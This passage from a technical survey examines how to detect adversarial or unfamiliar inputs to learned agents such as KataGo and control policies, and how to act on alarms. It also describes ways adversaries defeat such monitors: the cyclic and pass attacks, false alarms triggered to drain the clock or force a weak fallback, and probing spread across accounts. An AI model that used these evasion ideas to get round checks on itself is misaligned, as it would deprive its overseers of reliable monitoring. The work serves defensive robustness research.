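| Foreign inputs are all more than a distance τ from normal ones | Anything within τ of a training example | Yes, and uniformly if normal inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| Normal inputs fill a convex region without foreign inputs, and have a density | Anything that lies between training examples | Yes, but not uniformly |

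With τ = 20 and a training example at 690, the detector can safely accept 700. Without a training example within 20, it flags 700 whether or not it is normal. It never accepts a foreign input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples get closer together. The learner can measure the remaining false alarms on fresh normal data and keep collecting examples until they are rare enough. Garov and Chaudhuri also get positive results without a gap between normal and foreign inputs, if the two do not overlap and at least one has a density that varies smoothly.

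These conditions can still require a lot of data. If each of the eight numbers in the lander's state falls into one of ten ranges, there are 100 million combinations. A detector needs examples from all the combinations that occur often in normal flight, though these may be a small fraction of the total.

Fang and colleagues describe other cases in which learning works. In one, every region of the input space is reasonably common in either normal or foreign data, so a region that stays empty in a large training set must be foreign. In another, the number of possible inputs is finite. If normal and foreign data don't overlap, having finitely many possible inputs is both necessary and sufficient for standard fully connected networks, provided the network is large enough.

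Go satisfies the finite condition, but this helps little, because in the basic case the class of detectors must contain almost every way of dividing the inputs into normal and foreign. For Go's roughly 10^172 positions, the number of these divisions has about 3 × 10^171 digits.

### Why a robust detector is nearly a robust classifier

Tampering with observations is a more limited threat, because the attacker can change an input by at most a distance ε. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that if computing time doesn't matter, a detector that works against changes up to ε can be turned into a classifier that gives the right answer despite changes up to ε/2.

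The detector here either labels an input or rejects it. It is robust around a normal input x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the same label or rejects. A classifier that resists changes of up to ε/2 then works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the received input, and use its label if it gives one.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and use that label.

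If the attacker moved x by at most ε/2, the search succeeds, because x itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Anything else the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector must have labeled it correctly. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect ten errors can correct five.

The search is far too slow for real images, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that lack of data, rather than lack of computing, seems to be what limits robust classifiers. A detector whose claimed performance implies a classifier far better than any known one therefore deserves suspicion. Its robust accuracy should be at least

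1 − (false-positive rate + false-negative rate + ordinary error rate).

One detector for CIFAR-10 photographs had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% under changes of up to 4 units, which implies a slow classifier with 56% accuracy at 2 units. The best classifier known at the time had 10% accuracy. The adaptive attacks that the detector's developers had tried were therefore probably too weak. In 2021, Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied classifiers well beyond the state of the art.

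Results for defences with mathematically proven accuracy fit the theorem closely. At the time, a classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4/255 of the brightness range, and a detector had a proven accuracy of 37% for changes up to twice as large.

The reduction also works in reverse. If a Pong agent chose the right action for every frame within 0.01 of the true one, a slow detector could handle changes of up to 0.02 by rejecting any frame that has a neighbour within 0.01 on which the agent would act differently. The agent described earlier, which won at 0.01 and lost at 0.02, may not satisfy this condition, because it was tested against only five attacks, not every possible change.

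### Guarantees for learners that may refuse to answer

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) drop the limit on distance and allow any test inputs. To compensate, they let the learner see the whole batch of test inputs, without answers, before it decides which ones to reject. They also assume that the correct answers follow the same rule f in training and testing, and that f belongs to a known class of functions.

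The learner first trains a classifier h. An adversary who knows h and the learner's method then replaces any number of test inputs. The learner's algorithm, Rejectron, searches its hypothesis class for a function c that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees on more than a share ε of the test batch. It rejects every input on which c and h disagree, then repeats the search on the remaining inputs until it finds no such function.

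The true rule f is always a candidate for c, because it agrees with h on the training examples. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the batch among the inputs still accepted, the search would not have stopped. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it should rarely reject new normal inputs. With n training and n test examples and a class of VC dimension d, both the errors and the rejections of unaltered inputs stay below

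√((2d / n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For d = 10, δ = 1% and a million examples of each kind, this is 2%. For a large neural network the bound is much less useful. A VC dimension of ten million would require about nine trillion examples of each kind for a bound of 1%.

The guarantee can't limit how much of the altered batch the learner rejects, because sometimes the right response is to reject everything. Allowing arbitrary test inputs also requires more data. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for some classes the errors and rejections together can't fall faster than √(d/n), so halving them takes four times as many examples, compared with about twice as many in ordinary learning.

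In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) study learners that accept or reject the test distribution as a whole. With high probability, the learner must either reject or output a classifier whose error on the test distribution is at most ε. It must also accept with high probability when the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, which rules out always rejecting.

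One of their methods compares the training and test averages of the input variables and of their products, up to a fixed number of factors. If the averages nearly match, the learner fits a polynomial to the training data and predicts with its sign. This works for functions that two simple polynomials can enclose tightly from above and below, such as small decision trees. The training inputs must follow a known distribution, such as independent coin flips, but the test inputs may follow any distribution.

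Certifying accuracy can be much harder than learning. A monotone function's answer can change only from no to yes when an input switches on. Known methods learn such functions of d inputs in time that grows roughly like 2^√d, but Klivans and colleagues prove that any method that also certifies its accuracy needs time that grows like 2^d. For 361 inputs, ignoring constants, learning alone takes about 500,000 steps, while learning with certification takes about 5 × 10^108.

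### Which assumptions hold in games and control

The theorems assume independent training examples, but positions from one game depend on each other, and the distribution of self-play games changes as the network learns. A defender can avoid both problems by freezing the network and taking one position from each of many new games, though a million independent examples then require a million games.

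The requirement to see test inputs in advance is harder to satisfy. In Go, an adversary's next position depends on the victim's next move, so the victim cannot collect a batch of test positions before it plays. Goldwasser and colleagues note that when arbitrary inputs arrive one at a time, it is impossible to learn even an interval on a line, even if the learner is told the correct answer after each input.

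A supervising program could instead use the opponent's earlier games as the batch. Following Rejectron, it would train a second network to agree with KataGo on self-play positions and disagree with it on as many positions from those games as possible. This would produce disagreement wherever the training data allow it, rather than relying on the disagreements that happen to arise in an ordinary ensemble, so it might expose a ring that five ordinary networks all rate as safe. But if the engine had already lost most of those games while estimating its chances of winning at 99%, the losses would be a simpler warning.

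Self-play also violates the assumption that the training labels are correct. The rule f should give the result under perfect play, so it disagrees with the labels wherever both copies of the engine misplay a ring. Goldwasser and colleagues show that when even the best function in the class is wrong on a share η of examples, no method can guarantee error and rejection rates below the order of √η. For η = 0.1%, that is about 3%, up to a constant factor.

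Distance between inputs has little meaning in Go. A single stone can decide the game, so boards that differ at only one point often have different correct values. Tramèr's reduction therefore doesn't apply, because it requires every board within a given distance to have the same correct value. A gap between normal and foreign positions is also unlikely, because one move can turn a normal position into a foreign one by completing a ring of stones.

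Control tasks fit some of the theorems better. The size of a pixel change can be measured with a proper distance, so the reduction applies to single frames if each frame has one right action. The results on overlap also help explain why trajectory monitors score transitions, because new transitions may barely overlap with those from training even when the individual states overlap.

A robot's operator can often record observations at a new site before relying on the robot there. Those recordings could be used in a test that either certifies accuracy or gives no guarantee. However, they depend on how the robot moves while making them. The efficient methods of Klivans and colleagues also apply to much simpler functions than a deep value network.

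### What known rules offer in exchange

In the opening example, only more data could show whether 700 was normal. In Go, the rules already determine the correct value of every position, so a program with unlimited computing power could find every wrong value without any training data. The obstacle to detecting errors in Go is therefore computation, not the missing information that the impossibility theorems are about. For a robot in an unfamiliar place, however, information may be missing, since nobody knows the physics exactly.

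Known rules also weaken the assumption that the learner never sees foreign data. Anyone can set up a legal position with a large ring, even if self-play never produces one. Fang and colleagues note that detectors trained with some foreign examples do much better, but they exclude this case because such examples may not be available in practice. In Go, a defender can produce them at will and use a solver to label those small enough to solve, as Husna and Müller did with endgame puzzles. As with consistency checks, it is hard to know which positions to produce.

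The rules of the game determine which value estimates are wrong, but not which positions are unfamiliar. A defender can therefore avoid the ambiguity of the opening example by trying to detect errors rather than unfamiliar positions.

### Impossible for every distribution, or hard for the ones that occur

The impossibility theorems show that every detector fails in some possible world, but not that such a world is likely. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks because real data have helpful properties, such as a gap between normal and foreign inputs, and because the samples are closer to average than to the worst case. Fang and colleagues conclude that designers need different detectors for different settings rather than a single detector that works everywhere.

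A detector's average performance is a poor guide to how it will do against an adversary, which can search for states the detector misses. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that one error is enough, since an adversary can trigger it indefinitely. Even a perfect novelty detector would not flag an error that occurs in a familiar position.

But a Go adversary has less freedom than the proofs assume. In the example with A, B and C, the foreign source can produce any mixture of positions. A real opponent has to reach its positions through legal moves against a victim that also chooses moves, and the victim must misjudge those positions while the detector's score stays low. For a given detector, an adversary may be able to reach many such positions or none. The theorems don't settle which, so finding out requires training an adversary against that detector.

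## From an alarm to an action

A detector only produces a number, even if it has held up against a retrained adversary. Someone has to decide how high that number must be to interrupt the agent, and what the agent should do instead of its intended move. A poor choice of either can make a good detector useless.

### When most alarms are false

With a false-positive rate of 1% per move, an engine that makes 150 decisions in a game has a 78% chance (1 − 0.99^150) of raising at least one false alarm, if the checks are independent. To limit false alarms to 1% of games, the rate per move would have to be about one in 15,000. In practice, false alarms tend to come in runs, so they would affect fewer games than this calculation predicts. The conformal threshold on each game's highest score, described earlier, avoids the problem.

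Because attacks are rare, most alarms may still be false. Suppose that one game in 1,000 is adversarial, and the alarm goes off in 90% of adversarial games and 5% of ordinary ones. In 100,000 games there would be 90 genuine alarms and 4,995 false ones, so under 2% of alarms would be genuine. A person who had to respond to each one would probably soon stop looking carefully. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09% per game.

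The share of adversarial games can change quickly, because anyone who has learned an attack can repeat it. If half of one opponent's games are attacks, 95% of the alarms in games with that opponent are genuine. A supervising program could therefore use a mild response against new opponents and a drastic one against an opponent who has already won with an attack.

AUROC is a poor guide to the number of false alarms. For the stuck engine command in OOD-RL-Bench, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.919, but Mittag and colleagues found that a threshold that caught 95% of faulty steps also flagged 51% of normal ones. When all movements were larger, the best detector had a similar AUROC of 0.927 but flagged only 17% of normal steps.

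### Adding up evidence before time runs out

A program can reduce false alarms by combining evidence from many moves. Suppose a monitor checks after each opponent move whether a large group has lost a liberty. In this invented example, the sign appears after 20% of moves in ordinary games and 40% during an attack. A sequential probability ratio test keeps a running total, to which it adds

ln(0.4 / 0.2) = 0.69 if the sign appears, and ln(0.6 / 0.8) = −0.29 if it does not.

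The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold h. If the moves are independent and the 20% figure is right, the probability of an alarm in an ordinary game is at most e^(−h). A threshold of 4.6 therefore limits false alarms to 1% of games. During an attack the total rises by about 0.105 per move, so the alarm goes off after about 44 opponent moves. Allowing false alarms in 10% of games would cut this to 22.

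These figures assume that the attack begins when the monitor does. In ordinary play the total falls by about 0.09 per move, so after 30 ordinary moves it is about −2.7, and an attack needs another 26 moves to make up the difference. A cumulative sum avoids this because its total never falls below zero, but a false alarm can then start building up at any move. With 150 checks per game, a threshold of ln(150 / 0.01) = 9.6 is certain to keep false alarms below 1% of games, but an attack takes about 92 moves to reach it. Measuring the highest sums in ordinary games would probably allow a lower threshold.

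In the cyclic game described at the start, White needed more than 50 moves to surround the ring, so an alarm after 44 moves would be just in time and one after 92 would be useless. Average delay can hide this difference. If an alarm comes after 10 moves in half of all attacks and after 90 in the other half, the average is 50, but the engine can save the ring in only half the games.

A cumulative sum also needs a suitable quantity to add up. Mittag and colleagues expected their cumulative sum to do well on gradual drift, but other detectors did better. In another fault, movements were larger only while the main engine fired. The cumulative sum raised the alarm for this fault sooner than any other detector, after 146 steps on average, but its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than chance, so its alarms probably had little to do with the fault.

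### What the agent can do instead

More search helps only if the engine can find the right move in the time available. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost to an adversary and examined the last position in each that KataGo could still have won. It had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 visits it preferred a winning move in eight. The adversary in these games was an early version, trained against victims using at most 256 visits. Even a billion visits were not enough against the finished version. If 1% of moves triggered a search of 500,000 visits instead of 1,600, the engine would use about four times as much computing overall.

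Handing the move to another network helps only if that network doesn't make the same mistake. Neither separate self-play runs nor training on known cyclic positions has reliably prevented the mistake with rings.

A cautious policy requires a safe action. A car can often park, but a lander can't stop in mid-air. In Go the closest thing to doing nothing is to pass, which is how KataGo lost to the pass attack. A cautious engine would do better to connect its large groups or capture the stones around them. If it leads by 60 points, it can give up 20 to secure its biggest group and still win, but in an even game the same sacrifice would lose.

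A human supervisor has to be available in time and make the decision better than the agent would. A novice can learn to save a threatened ring, but would play most other positions far worse than KataGo. So it would make sense to ask the person a narrow question, such as whether a particular group is in danger, and let the engine continue if the answer is no.

### A rule that stopped one attack

A hand-written rule can prevent an error without an alarm if someone can define the error exactly. For example, Wang and colleagues' defence against the pass attack lets KataGo pass only if it has no legal moves left outside territory that is certainly its own. Territory counts as certain only if the groups around it would survive any number of opponent moves in a row, which a known algorithm can check quickly. The rule also stops KataGo from playing inside this territory, where it might otherwise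 fill its own liberties while waiting for the game to end.

The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched KataGo. The rule also stopped a much cruder attack, which played random stones near the edge of the board and had won 45% of its games as White against the unpatched network without search. The patch made KataGo only about 30 Elo weaker. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one without search, and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits.

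Retraining against the patched version then produced the cyclic attack, which also beats the unpatched network, so the rule hadn't created that weakness.

But the rule created another weakness. In a seki, opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones, so both players should leave the area alone. Wang and colleagues show a position in which the unpatched KataGo, playing Black, passes and wins by 8.5 points. The patched version isn't allowed to pass, so it plays into the seki and loses by 25.5. They discovered this when another adversary, which had started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up such positions. This adversary beat the patched version but lost to the unpatched one.

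### Risk and coverage

When an agent can hand over some of its decisions, a risk–coverage curve shows how much this reduces its errors. Coverage is the share of decisions the agent still makes itself, and risk is the share of those that are wrong. For the nine positions used earlier to explain AUROC, four of them misjudged, the curve has these points:

| Threshold | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
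| No alarm | 100% | 44% |
| 0.85 | 89% | 38% |
| 0.65 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.45 | 44% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 0% |

Handing over positions at random would leave the risk at 44% on average at any coverage, so by this measure it doesn't help. But the curve treats each decision separately, and in a game one good move can prevent many later mistakes. A better curve for games would plot the share of games lost against the share of moves handed over.

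### Agents that ask for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured something close to this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to run right. In the test levels the coin was elsewhere, and the agent tended to ignore it. A second agent, trained on the test levels, acted as the expert and chose the action whenever the first agent asked for help.

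They compared five measures of confidence, such as the highest action probability, with a novelty score called Deep SVDD. Deep SVDD trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point, then scores each input by its distance from that point. For each method, they ran 1,000 levels at a range of thresholds and plotted average reward against the share of steps on which the agent asked for help.

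Every method did better than never asking the expert for help. Deep SVDD clearly beat the confidence measures when it used the agent's hidden features, but barely beat them when it used raw images. Asking at random, with the same probability at every step, also beat the confidence measures and did about as well as Deep SVDD. The confidence-based agents asked mostly at the far right wall, after they had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues suspect random asking worked because it brought in the expert earlier.

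To see how much better an agent could do, they trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. One received the raw image and asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's hidden features and asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. The hidden features apparently contained no information about the coin, so no alarm built on them could have responded to it. KataGo's features may likewise contain no information about vulnerable rings.

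In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. They applied a penalty for each step of expert control, varying it from zero to roughly the average reward per step. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking the expert at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Confidence measures did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments.

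That comparison may be unfair to Deep SVDD. Danesh and colleagues used a software library's default settings. Their appendix also says the agent asks for help when its anomaly score is below the threshold, the reverse of the rule in the main text. This may be only a mistake in the description, but if the code did the same, the agent asked for help in the states that looked most familiar. Given these problems and the opposite result in CoinRun, there is no good reason to prefer either kind of score in general.

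Badly chosen thresholds don't seem to explain the weak results. Danesh and colleagues chose them by having a weakened agent perform the training tasks with the normal agent as its expert. Choosing them on the real test tasks instead made little difference in most environments. Replacing the whole method with a network trained on the test tasks improved results substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. This suggests that comparing one score with one threshold is too simple a rule for deciding when to ask for help.

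Neither work tested the agent against an opponent trained to exploit it. Random checks have an advantage against such an opponent because it can't avoid them by keeping a detector score low. Suppose a victim makes 50 moves while it can still save its ring, and each move independently has a 5% chance of triggering a check. The probability of at least one check in time is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A check helps only if whoever performs it recognises the danger.

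### Gating overconfident moves in Go

An agent can block its own doubtful moves instead of asking for help. *Belief-Guided Decision Making with Uncertainty Gating in the Game of Go* (Yaghoubi, Bastanfard and colleagues, July 2026) proposes this for engines on hardware too slow for deep search. The design is a small transformer with a policy head and a separate "belief" head, which is meant to estimate how reliable and stable the position is. When the belief head indicates high risk, a gate suppresses moves that the policy rates too confidently.

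The gate has no published formula or threshold. It is also unclear how it selects which moves to suppress, since the belief head first averages the features of all 361 points into one list of numbers. The published pretraining procedure trains the network only to predict the moves in game records, with no target for uncertainty.

Yaghoubi and colleagues claim better win rates without search, professional-level play on limited hardware and 30% fewer endgame blunders. Their evidence is training curves, a few example positions and a correlation between low belief error and accurate move prediction. The correlation is weak evidence for the gate, because easy positions would probably have both low belief error and accurate predictions even if the gate did nothing. They report no matches against KataGo, an AlphaZero-style engine or their own network without the gate, and no tests on adversarial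 positions. The idea may still be sound, but a test would need to compare the same network with the gate on and off, both in ordinary games and against an adversary trained to beat the gated version.

### Opponents who want the alarm to go off

An opponent can also exploit false alarms. Suppose an engine has an hour for the whole game, and each alarm triggers a five-minute search. An opponent who sets off twelve alarms with strange but harmless moves has used up the hour. If the engine limits the number of alarms to save time, the opponent can trigger that many and then begin the real attack.

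A weak fallback is an even better target. If the engine beats an opponent in 99% of games but its fallback would win only 60%, the opponent can raise their win rate from 1% to 40% by forcing a handover every time, without finding any error in the engine's play. A person on call may also raise the threshold or switch the alarm off after enough false alarms.

The retraining test proposed earlier would miss all of this, because it counts a game with an early alarm as a loss for the adversary. A second adversary should therefore train against the complete system, including the fallback and the clock, rewarded only by the result of the game. Training of this kind, against KataGo with its rule in place, exposed the seki weakness.

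### Watching across games

A stateful defence keeps records from one game to the next and checks them for repeated probing. Wang and colleagues' cyclic adversary needed about a million training games, and their pass adversary needed about 92,000. A company that offered its engine only as an online service might notice one user playing thousands of odd games, although an attacker could spread them over many accounts. KataGo is open source, so attackers can train against their own copies, where nobody can watch for probing. An attack developed elsewhere may also work without any probing of its target, as Pelrine's wins against a bot on a Go server showed.

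An engine can also check its win estimates against the results of finished games. Suppose it records its estimated win probability at move 100 of every game. If it is calibrated and the estimate is 99% in ten independent games, it will lose two or more of them only 0.4% of the time. Two such losses to the same opponent would be a good reason to switch to a more cautious policy in later games, though if the engine played ten such games against each of 1,000 opponents, about four would set off this alarm by chance. The alarm comes only after two losses, which is acceptable on a Go server but not in a self-driving car, where the losses would be crashes.
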